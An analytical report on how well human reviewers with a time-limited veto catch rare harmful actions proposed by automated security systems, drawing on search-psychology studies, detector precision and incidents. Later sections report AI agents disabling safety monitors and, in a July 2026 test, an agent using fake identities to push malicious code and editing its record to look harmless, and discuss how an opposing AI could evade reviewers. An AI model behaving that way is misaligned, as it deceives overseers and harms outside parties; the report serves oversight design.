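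Better descriptions would not prevent every miss either. They can help approvers decide well only if approvers read them, and Yan's participants approved much of the overreach even after reading plain accounts of it.

### The experiment that nobody has run

No published study appears to have varied how often harmful actions occur while people hold a time-limited veto over them. Sawyer and Hancock varied the rate of attacks, but their participants weren't judging a machine's decisions. Anthropic's testers did judge a machine's decisions, but each saw only one dangerous command. In Yan's study, the proportion of prompts that involved overreach differed between groups, but only because the study was comparing permission systems, and the proportion was never low. Neither of these two studies of AI assistants tested a time-limited veto, because actions that needed approval waited for an answer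 instead of running if the person did nothing.

Showing each person many targets at realistic rates would take far too long, but Anthropic's method avoids this by showing many people one target each. Researchers could give one group a session with no harmful actions until the last, and another group a session in which one action in five was harmful. Both sessions would end with the same harmful action, which would run unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds. Comparing how often the two groups stopped it would show the effect of rarity in the veto task itself. About 435 people per group, fewer in total than Anthropic has already tested, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%.

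## Whether feedback, test items or more reviewers reduce the misses

No published study appears to have tested a remedy for missed harmful actions in the veto task, so the evidence comes from studies of people searching for letters, weapons, cancers and diseased blood cells. In those searches, a remedy can lower the miss rate at every level of prevalence or narrow the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets. Psychologists usually study the gap because they want to explain the low-prevalence effect, but either improvement would be useful to a security team.

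In their 2026 review of earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, Becker and colleagues report that filming people while they searched improved their detection overall but left the effect as large as before. Researchers therefore count filming as a failure, even though it reduced misses.

### Attempts to make people search more thoroughly

Most of the methods that failed were meant to slow people down or make them look at more of the display. In some experiments volunteers had to wait before answering, and the effect persisted. Chen and Howe explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that a forced delay can prevent hasty key presses in an easy search, but longer search times do not reduce misses in a difficult one. Showing half the items first and the other half afterwards didn't help either.

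Two research groups used an eye tracker to show people, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect stayed the same size. A review screen that marks the details a reviewer has not opened would work in much the same way, so these results suggest it would not help much either. They are not evidence against a screen that shows the reviewer the decisive fact directly.

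### Asking for the most suspicious item

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues eliminated the effect by changing the instructions. They asked people to pick the item in each display that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. When a display contained a target, people frequently picked it, even if targets were rare.

The likely reason is that this question removes both decisions that rarity distorts. People who must pick something cannot give up and answer "nothing there", and they don't have to decide whether any item is suspicious enough to flag. They only have to rank the items, and the radiology experiments on AUC suggested that rarity has little effect on ranking.

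The drawback is something like a false alarm on every display without a target, or 99 of every 100 displays at 1% prevalence. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to avoid this by adding a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned at that step because people again had to set a criterion for saying yes, and could reject the right item because targets were rare.

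A security team could use the first step alone. A reviewer would see 20 proposed actions at a time and pick the one most likely to be harmful, and the system would hold that action for investigation even if the reviewer thought it was harmless. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one batch in 50 would contain one, so up to 2% of the investigated actions would be harmful instead of 0.1%. But 5% of all actions would be delayed, and the investigator would still have to decide whether each one was harmful when few were. The method would help only if the investigator had more time or better evidence than the reviewer.

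### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues had more success in 2007 with short bursts of frequent targets. According to Chen and Howe, volunteers first did 300 practice searches of X-rayed luggage, half of them with a target. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of these held a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted this work. In each burst, half the bags held a target and the volunteers got feedback.

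People did as well on the rare targets as on the frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts lowered their criterion without making them better at telling weapons from harmless objects. Later studies of cytologists and baggage screeners also found a lower criterion after a burst, and some improvement in d′. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve d′ only in tasks where rarity had reduced it.

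The method adds a lot of work, since the volunteers searched 400 extra bags for every 1,000 real ones. Its effect also wears off over a few dozen searches, so if a reviewer judges one action a minute, a practice session at the start of the shift would lose most of its effect within about an hour.

### Test items scattered among real cases

Becker and colleagues tried spreading the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among twelve letter shapes. Each student completed 250 searches at 10% prevalence without feedback, and another 250 with 50 extra searches added. For 52 students, the extra searches came in a single burst, and half the displays held a T. For the other 50, the extra searches were test items scattered at random, and every display held a T. After each extra search, students learned whether the display had held a T, and a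 red circle marked any T they had been shown.

Both methods helped people detect more real targets, by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not reliably increase. People also took slightly longer to answer "absent" (about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

False alarms may not have increased only because of the task used. A T is hard to find among Ls but easy to recognise once found, so people had little reason to report one that wasn't there. Wolfe's volunteers raised more false alarms when they searched luggage, and reviewing a questionable network action is probably more like searching a cluttered bag than looking for a letter.

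The next experiment tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the real displays. When all the test items contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other, although they searched for longer. The benefit for each letter grew with its share of the test items.

Eye tracking of 32 people suggested that test items help by changing where people look first. With test items added, people found 76% of the real targets instead of 68%. They still inspected about 17 of the 24 items before answering "absent", but they began with the shapes that resembled the more common test letter. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They were about as likely as without test items to look at a target and fail to report it.

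Feedback helped but wasn't essential. In the last experiment, with 81 people, test items improved detection of the more common test letter even when nothing distinguished them from real searches. Detection of the less common test letter improved only with feedback, and only slightly. Becker and colleagues point out that people miss about 30% of test items, and that a test item nobody notices can't make targets seem more common. Feedback makes sure that people see the test items they missed.

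Planted tests may not help a reviewer with a veto catch a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. Managers could also misread the results, because the reviewer's test scores would improve while the risk from unfamiliar harms stayed the same.

The evidence is less clear on how closely a test item has to resemble the real target. Wolfe's bursts helped even though their guns and knives were different from the ones in the real searches. In another of the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently. But putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of test weapons might prompt people to look for weapons in general, though they stress that this needs testing.

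Harmful actions are harder to group in this way because they share only their consequences. An action that cuts off payroll and one that deletes a backup may look nothing alike on the screen. A varied set of tests might teach reviewers to ask what each action would break, a question that would also apply to harms outside the set, but no experiment has tried this.

### Threat image projection

Many countries already require test items in airport baggage screening, through a system called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and reveals that it was a test as soon as the screener detects it. Airports mainly use the system to train and monitor staff. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training.

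The field evidence is favourable but limited. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, such as staffing or equipment. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how the number, timing and variety of images affect the results. Screeners can also get better at finding the images in the library without getting equally good at finding a real threat that looks different.

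In a veto queue, the software would add a fictional harmful action that could never run. If the reviewer stopped it, the screen would identify it as a test. If the time for a veto ran out first, the screen would show the reviewer what they had missed. That second message would be especially useful because reviewers seldom hear about real misses.

Test items would take a lot of the reviewer's time. If one real action in 1,000 were harmful, raising the apparent prevalence to 10% would require adding about 110 test items for every 1,000 real actions.

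Chen and Howe asked whether the time spent on test items would be better spent on a second reader. They compared test items with the system used for mammograms in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each case and a third settles disagreements. In the test-item method, one person read each image and used the time saved for test items, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew why the test items were there, because it would be hard to hide this from professionals.

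In the first experiment, people searched for a faint T on a noisy background. They took about 23 seconds to answer "absent" with test items, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. The data favoured a higher hit rate with test items by odds of about 9 to 1, but also a higher false-alarm rate by about 6 to 1. In the second experiment, which used blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits and false alarms both rose with test items and sensitivity was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

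Only 14 people did the first readings in each experiment, so a modest gain in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed. The result is also less discouraging for a veto than for breast screening. If letting a harmful action run is far worse than stopping a correct one, a team may want a lower criterion even without better sensitivity.

### Rewards, false feedback and reminders

Monetary rewards can reduce the effect, though not reliably. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for three targets, the rarest of which appeared in 5% of displays. One group earned the most points for finding the rarest target, and another earned the same for each. The unequal rewards reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The comparison was exploratory and covered only misses and response times, so it is unknown whether the unequal rewards also increased false alarms. Two earlier studies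 of rewards had contradictory findings.

A team that paid its reviewers for each justified veto would hardly ever pay anyone, because harmful actions are so rare. Paying them for vetoing test items as well would solve that problem, but they would then be paid mainly for catching the kinds of harm in the tests.

Kunar and colleagues used false feedback instead of money. Sixty volunteers without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms at 4% prevalence. After each block, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and their d′ did not change. Volunteers told they were doing better than average performed no differently from those given no feedback.

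In a second experiment, people were told that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms, in an attempt to reduce both. Their false alarms increased and their misses did not reliably fall. An employer has good reasons not to give its staff false feedback anyway, and test items would let it report true miss rates.

Reminders of why the task matters had a milder effect. Volunteers who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer Ts in a letter search. In the mammogram search, a pledge made no difference, but reading a passage about the dangers of a missed diagnosis reduced missed cancers. Neither the pledge nor the passage caused a detectable rise in false alarms, but each group had only 20 people, and the passage did lower the criterion, meaning people were more willing to report a cancer. Such a reminder is easy to give, but it may add little for professionals who already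 know what is at stake.

### Majority votes and single vetoes

Whether adding reviewers reduces misses depends on how the team combines their answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the prevalence in advance and received no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority of seven answers raised the miss rate further but reduced false alarms.

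The reason is easiest to see with three people. Suppose each recognises a target with probability p, independently of the others. A majority recognises it if all three do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1−p). The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1−p)

If three reviewers judge independently and each catches a target with probability p, a majority catches it with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. With a miss rate of 51.1%, p is 0.489 and the majority misses 51.7%, only slightly more than one reviewer because p is close to one half. For a subtle target that each reviewer misses 70% of the time, a majority of three would miss 78% and a majority of seven 87%.

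A team could instead let any one reviewer stop an action. A harmful action would then run only if all three reviewers missed it, which has probability (1−p)³. The table compares the rules for 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. It uses the 51.1% miss rate and assumes that each reviewer wrongly stops 2% of correct actions.

| Who can stop an action | Harmful actions missed | Correct actions stopped |
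|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 51.1% | about 200 |
| A majority of three | 51.7% | about 12 |
| Any one of three | 13.3% | about 590 |

Three independent reviewers together have better evidence than one, but which errors they reduce depends on the voting rule. Requiring a majority to veto an action reduces only wrong vetoes. Letting any one reviewer veto it sharply reduces misses but almost triples wrong vetoes.

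The 13.3% figure assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that half of the harmful actions are so well disguised that every reviewer misses them, and each reviewer misses only 2.2% of the rest. Each reviewer's miss rate is still 51.1%, but three reviewers with separate vetoes would together miss about 50%, barely better than one. This kind of overlap is likely when every reviewer reads the same misleading description, and a team can't detect it from individual miss rates alone.

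More reviewers do provide cover for absences. If three reviewers are each away during one window in five, independently of the others, all three are away in fewer than one window in 100. This helps only if they don't relax on the assumption that somebody else is checking.

### The evidence on double reading

Researchers disagree about whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, and about what a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues found. Kunar and colleagues cite that study as evidence that double reading helps, while Chen and Howe cite it as evidence that double reading is a particularly poor strategy, because when one searcher misses a target the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues also count the study as a negative result, but acknowledge a later experiment by Kunar and others in which double reading did help.

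The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. Two people can miss fewer rare targets than one person does and still miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

How pairs settle disagreements also matters. In the Victorian system, a third radiologist sees a case only if the first two disagree, so the final decision is equivalent to a majority vote of three. If the first two both miss a cancer, nobody else looks at the case. This system works well enough when each reader finds most cancers, but it is worse than a single reading for a cancer that most readers miss.

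Reviewers could also divide the work by type of target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a study by Menneer and others in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type than when everyone looked for every type. One reviewer could watch for actions that interrupt business while another watches for actions that lock people out of their accounts. But each type of harm would then have only one person looking for it, and nobody would be looking for a harm that fits neither description.

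### Balanced feedback and pooled probabilities

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants classified blood cells, and 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. One image in three came from a separate set with known answers, and participants received feedback on these. The feedback images were 20% cancerous for some participants and 50% cancerous for others.

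When 20% of the cells in both sets were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy ones. With balanced feedback they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates came closer together. The feedback may not explain the whole change, because balancing it also raised the share of cancerous cells among everything people saw from 20% to 30%.

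Some participants gave the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. With 20% feedback, the majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the average of nine probabilities missed fewer. The probabilities were still systematically too low. In one example set, about three-quarters of the cells that the group rated between roughly 29% and 43% were cancerous.

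Epping and colleagues corrected this with a formula that they fitted to the images with known answers. If p is the original probability and f the corrected one, then

ln(f / (1−f)) = α ln(p / (1−p)) + β

The number α spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together, and β shifts them all up or down. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a group average of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes". Correcting first each person's answers and then the group's average reduced the misses to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

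This is one of the best results for any remedy, because misses fell so far while false alarms stayed low. It worked because the group's ratings already separated the cells well and only the cut-off was in the wrong place. A security team would find it hard to copy, because the team would need nine people to rate each action before the window closed and enough known harmful actions to fit the formula. At 0.1% prevalence, an accurate probability of harm would seldom exceed 50%, so the team would have to stop actions at a much lower probability, chosen according to how harmful misses are compared with wrong vetoes.

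### Machine screening that sends people only suspicious actions

If rarity causes misses, software could make harmful actions less rare by sending people only the suspicious ones. How much this helps depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured it for software that looks for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI assistant. If π is the share of cases that are attacks, then

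precision = π × (attacks flagged) / [π × (attacks flagged) + (1−π) × (harmless cases flagged)]

where both flagging rates are proportions. One of their detectors flagged 77% of attacks and 19% of harmless cases. Among every 1,000 cases with 20 attacks, it would flag about 15 attacks and 188 harmless cases, a precision of 7.6%. The table gives its results alongside those of two other detectors, with the last two figures in the right-hand column calculated from the formula.

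| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision at 2% attacks | Precision at 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Model that reads the sequence of actions | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck, run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 2.3% |

AlignmentCheck is a published set of instructions for a language model to judge whether an assistant's actions still serve the user's request. Its figures, in the last row, come from different test cases, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. All three detectors judged finished sessions, but software that screens actions for a human veto would have to judge each action before it ran.

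At 0.1% prevalence, reviewers would see mostly harmless cases whichever detector they used. With the simplest one, 10,000 cases would produce about 1,900 flags, of which eight would be real attacks. Attacks would make up about 0.4% of the flagged cases, four times the original rate but still lower than in almost any laboratory experiment. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier, which caught 83% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones, would raise that share to about 17%.

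Precision figures also depend on which harmless cases a study includes. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the mix of ordinary and deliberately confusing harmless cases, the simplest detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when 2% of cases were attacks. Another detector looked almost perfect on one set of cases but ranked the cases in a second set no better than chance, apparently because it had learned quirks in how the first set was made.

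Reviewers never see the attacks that a detector doesn't flag. With the simplest detector, a reviewer who caught 90% of flagged attacks would catch only 69% of all attacks. But the reviewer would have about a fifth as many cases and could spend five times as long on each. That extra time may help more than the increase in prevalence, provided the reviewer uses it to open records that show what an action would do.

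Kunar and colleagues report that computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious items without hiding the rest, reduces the low-prevalence effect when its marks are accurate. They also report that people rely on it too much and miss more cancers when it is wrong.

People may also judge cases differently when they know, or guess, that a machine has selected them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies that were difficult for a machine to classify. Some participants saw an even split between smooth and non-smooth galaxies, and the others saw a 90% to 10% split. Nobody received feedback or knew the split.

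Participants who saw an uneven mix of galaxies were worse at recognising the more common kind, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. They correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the pictures, 72% when they made up half and 79% when they made up 10%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, but they call the evidence for this inconclusive. A reviewer who expects many flagged actions to be harmful might likewise start blocking correct ones. Most detectors have much lower precision, though, so the reviewer would probably soon learn to expect fewer harmful actions.

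### AI reviewers and stated error rates

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system would avoid boredom, but an AI reviewer can also check less when it believes that errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, explains why that can be sensible. Checking costs time on every case and pays off only when there is an error to find. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

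κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, c is the cost of an error that gets through and R is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, a missed one would have to cost more than 5,010 minutes, or about 84 hours, before a reviewer who followed this rule would check anything. A harmful action that shut down a hospital's network would easily pass that test, but the reviewer has to know the cost.

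Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that compared figures in AI-written business briefs with the original company filings. Given the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common, but it switched abruptly between checking and not checking near the point where the stated costs broke even. When given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

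This is a single experiment on one AI model by an independent researcher. The model responded to a stated error rate, whereas people also learn from long runs of harmless cases. This difference may make the problem easier to control in an AI reviewer. If the software starts each review afresh, the AI has no such run to learn from. Anthropic's classifier, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands, was no less likely to block them late in a session. A security team could also instruct an AI reviewer to open the same records for every action, whatever the error rate, and use software logs to confirm that it had.

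## What wrong vetoes cost and what a deliberate opponent changes

The easiest way to make a reviewer miss fewer harmful actions is to have the reviewer stop more actions of every kind. False feedback and bursts of frequent targets worked largely this way. A false alarm has little consequence for a laboratory volunteer, but in network defence a wrong veto cancels a protective measure, perhaps while an intruder is at work.

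### The price of a lower cut-off

Suppose a defence system proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and the reviewer's d′ is 2. All of the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose also that letting a harmful action run costs 1,000 times as much as stopping a correct one. There are 999 correct actions for each harmful one, so the formula for the ideal cut-off gives

β = 999 × (1 / 1,000) ≈ 1

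A β of 1 puts the cut-off at 1.0, midway between the centres of the two curves. The reviewer then stops 84% of the harmful actions (about 8 of the 10) and 16% of the correct ones (about 1,600 of the 9,990), so only about one veto in 190 is justified.

Few managers would accept that. If they insist that the reviewer stop no more than 1% of correct actions, or about 100, the cut-off has to move to 2.33, because 1% of the curve for correct actions lies above that point. Only 37% of the curve for harmful actions lies above it, so the reviewer now stops about 4 of the 10.

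If better information raises d′ to 4, the cut-off stays at 2.33, because the 1% limit depends only on the correct actions. The curve for harmful actions is now centred on 4, so 95% of it lies above the cut-off. The reviewer stops more than 9 of the 10 harmful actions.

The last column of the table adds up the damage, counting each wrong veto as 1 and each miss as 1,000.

| Reviewer | Cut-off | Harmful actions stopped | Correct actions stopped | Total cost |
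|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| d′ = 2, ideal cut-off | 1.0 | 8.4 | about 1,585 | about 3,170 |
| d′ = 2, 1% limit | 2.33 | 3.7 | about 100 | about 6,380 |
| d′ = 4, 1% limit | 2.33 | 9.5 | about 100 | about 570 |

Moving the cut-off from 1.0 to 2.33 prevents nearly 1,500 wrong vetoes but lets almost five more harmful actions run. A manager who changes only the cut-off reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better evidence reduces both. The last row has fewer than a third as many misses as the second row and about a sixteenth as many wrong vetoes.

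Someone also has to review the vetoed actions, or the team will never learn which vetoes were wrong. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, reviewing the vetoes in the second row would take about 133 hours of work, compared with about nine under the 1% limit.

Even a 1% rate of wrong vetoes may be too high for a busy system. Erbacher applies a false-positive rate of 0.37% to software that inspects every packet of data entering a large network, using a traffic figure from 2011. The software would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift. A defence system would propose far fewer actions than there are packets, but at 1%, a million proposals a day would still produce 10,000 wrong vetoes.

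### Defences that did not run

The 1,000-to-1 ratio is based on a wrong veto being a nuisance, which it often would be. If a reviewer stops the system from revoking a stolen password, nothing happens unless the thief uses it, in which case the veto has let a real attack proceed.

The US retailer Target had a defence of this kind in 2013, when intruders stole 40 million credit card numbers and the personal details of 70 million people. Its FireEye security system could automatically delete malicious software it detected. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), which summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that two people who audited the system after the breach said Target's security team had turned this function off. The system detected the intruders' software, but nobody acted on the warning.

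BGR, also drawing on the Businessweek investigation, reports that Target's staff are thought to have still distrusted the system, which Target had bought only six months earlier. The security chief of another company told Businessweek that security teams typically want "that last decision point" for themselves. A report for the US Senate Commerce Committee also found that Target had apparently missed chances to stop the breach, but it relied on press reports and published expert analyses, so it adds little independent confirmation.

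Something similar happened before the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* reports that anti-malware software detected two hacking tools on the employee's computer on 31 March but took no action because it was in "monitor mode". The attackers released their ransomware 44 days later, on 14 May. The law firm BLG (2022) adds that an independent hospital and the Department of Health did act on alerts in the final week and blocked the ransomware, partly by forcing password resets.

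In both cases, the organisation had in effect vetoed every automatic response in advance, and then people failed to respond themselves. No reviewer vetoed a particular action. These cases show how much harm a missing defence can allow, but not how often the harm is that great. If the same setting once stopped software from wrongly shutting down a hospital ward's computers, there would have been no breach to investigate.

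A reviewer can do more harm than good even if only a small share of wrong vetoes are harmful. In the example with a d′ of 2, suppose that one correct action in 100 would have halted an attack as damaging as a harmful action, and that vetoing the other 99 does no harm. With the cut-off at 1.0, the reviewer lets 1.6 harmful actions run, and the 1,585 wrong vetoes let about 16 attacks proceed. The total is more than 17 serious harms, compared with 10 if there were no reviewer.

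The average wrong veto is now a hundredth as bad as a miss, instead of a thousandth. β rises to about 10, and the ideal cut-off moves to 2.15, where the reviewer stops about 4 of the 10 harmful actions and about 160 correct ones. This is close to the result under the 1% limit. A manager who complains about wrong vetoes may therefore be right, even if the complaints make the reviewer miss more harmful actions.

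Erbacher argues that in ordinary intrusion detection, correctly ignoring harmless traffic has no security value. A veto is different because the harmless cases are defensive actions, which help the organisation only if the reviewer lets them run.

### The Microsoft lockouts of April 2025

Automated defences sometimes harm the people they protect. On 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, had blocked legitimate accounts because of supposedly leaked credentials. In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), a specialist in Microsoft's services describes losing access to his own account.

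Microsoft had discovered that it was wrongly keeping copies of some refresh tokens, which let people stay signed in without re-entering their password. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution. It told customers that the cancellation "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. It dated the alerts to 20 April, a day later than in the specialist's records.

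There were clues that the alerts were false. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the affected accounts had unique, unused passwords. The specialist also saw in his logs that the component that revoked his access had first appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC and acted on his account at 05:01. This suggested that Microsoft had just switched on something new.

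A person could probably have recognised the error, but Microsoft's staff were best placed to do so because they knew about the cancelled tokens and could see alerts arriving from many customers at once. The specialist's organisation had only one blocked account, so a reviewer there would have seen a single plausible report of a leaked password, early on a holiday weekend. The reviewer would have needed skill and some luck to find the clues in the logs within a veto window of a few minutes.

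Recognising the error might not have led to a veto either. The specialist suspected a false alarm but reset his password anyway, because "you shouldn't take chances with passwords". That was sensible, since a reset is quick and ignoring a real leak could be disastrous. A reviewer with the same doubt would have had good reason to let the lockout go ahead. The same deference could be very harmful in other cases, such as when the account belongs to the only person able to restart a hospital's systems.

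A veto over individual actions also can't prevent some of the harm that security software can do. Dark Reading's *When Cybersecurity Tools Backfire* explains that the July 2024 outage that hit airlines, banks and hospitals came from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike. The update was not a defensive action that a reviewer could have stopped.

### Errors that an opponent chooses

Microsoft's false alerts came with clues partly because nobody had tried to remove those clues. Ordinary errors don't depend on what the reviewer is good at noticing, but a deliberate opponent, whether a human intruder or an AI system working against its operators, may be able to choose a harmful action that the reviewer is likely to miss.

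An opponent can choose an action that looks routine, which lowers the reviewer's d′ for that action. It can also choose a kind of harm the reviewer has never seen, which practice with familiar test items may not help them catch. It can also wait until harmful actions have been rare for a long time, when the reviewer demands the most evidence before using the veto.

A deliberate opponent can choose which kind of harmful action to attempt, so a reviewer's average performance is a poor guide to performance against one. Suppose ordinary errors produce ten equally common kinds of harmful action, and a reviewer stops 90% of each of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. The reviewer stops 82% of the harmful actions caused by ordinary errors, but only 10% of those attempted by an opponent who knows or guesses the weakness and uses only the tenth kind.

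The effect is similar in the example with 10,000 actions. At the 1% limit, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 stops 37% of harmful actions. If an opponent finds an action for which d′ is only 0.5, the same reviewer stops about 3% of the opponent's attempts. Lowering the cut-off to 1.0 would raise this share to 31% but would also produce about 1,600 wrong vetoes.

Whether an action is harmful can depend on a single detail. Anthropic gives the example of a command that uploads code, which is routine if the destination is the team's private storage but a leak if the destination is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks the destination before the upload runs. A human reviewer would also need to know the destination, preferably from a source that the opponent can't edit.

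Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second test included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from learning particular cases. But the test did not measure how the classifier would do against an opponent that kept changing its attacks in response to each block.

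### What AI agents have done so far

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that AI agents have attacked real systems, but it did not test a human veto.

There appears to be no public case of an AI system inducing a defence system to harm its own side. The closest reports, such as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, describe agents that weakened the monitoring of AI systems, which removes a defence without turning it against its owner. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a harmful action induced by an AI could easily be mistaken for an ordinary error.

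An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a better idea of how a human check might fare. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious action, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public software project.

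A software project's maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, decides which changes to accept. The agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

This result is encouraging because a person caught a deliberate deception by an AI agent. But the maintainer had two advantages over a reviewer with a veto. The code could not enter the project without approval, so doing nothing would also have kept it out. People are also naturally suspicious of a stranger's code, whereas a reviewer of automated defences sees proposals from a trusted system. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

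The agent's edits to its own record could also undermine a veto. If an opponent can change the description, logs or messages that a reviewer consults, a longer veto window just gives the reviewer more time to read false information.

### Ten attempts against a weak check

A check that misses most harmful actions can still be useful against an opponent that has to act more than once. Suppose a reviewer stops each attempt with probability 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. If the opponent makes ten independent attempts, all ten get past the reviewer with probability 0.864¹⁰, or about 23%, so the reviewer stops at least one about 77% of the time.

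Catching one unsanctioned action can reveal others. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic from a single run, stopped all related tests within about an hour, and found the other unsanctioned actions by examining all 122 runs. The warning came from general network monitoring, not from a person approving actions, but a justified veto could prompt the same kind of search.

The risk of exposure might also deter an opponent. With a 13.6% chance of being caught, the opponent should expect to lose by trying only if the harm to it from exposure would be more than about six times its gain from success (0.864 / 0.136 ≈ 6.4). An AI system that expected its operators to shut it down after one catch might well hold back. This assumes that the opponent weighs the risks sensibly, which an agent stuck on a test may not do.

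However, the 77% is the chance that the reviewer catches at least one attempt in the series, and several may succeed before then. On average, an opponent that kept trying would get about six harmful actions through before the reviewer stopped one. The team also has to recognise that the action it stopped was deliberate. Under the 1% limit, the reviewer stops about 100 correct actions in every 10,000, and investigators who find one harmful action alongside them may put it down to an ordinary fault.

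The 77% also depends on how much reviewers differ in how often they check. Anthropic showed each tester only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the 13.6% whether everyone checks occasionally or a few people always check and the rest never do. If the same reviewer sees all ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one differs greatly between these two cases.

| What could produce an average of 13.6% | Chance that a reviewer stops at least one of ten |
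|---|---|
| Every reviewer stops each attempt with probability 13.6% | 77% |
| Half of reviewers stop each attempt with probability 27.2%, and half never stop any | 48% |
| 13.6% of reviewers stop every attempt, and the rest never stop any | 13.6% |

A team could avoid this problem by sending each action to a reviewer chosen at random, which would bring all three rows back to about 77%. Random assignment wouldn't help if the attempts shared a disguise that fooled everyone. It also wouldn't help much if the opponent waited until reviewers were tired. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured late in long sessions, reviewers would catch at least one of ten independent attempts only about 40% of the time.

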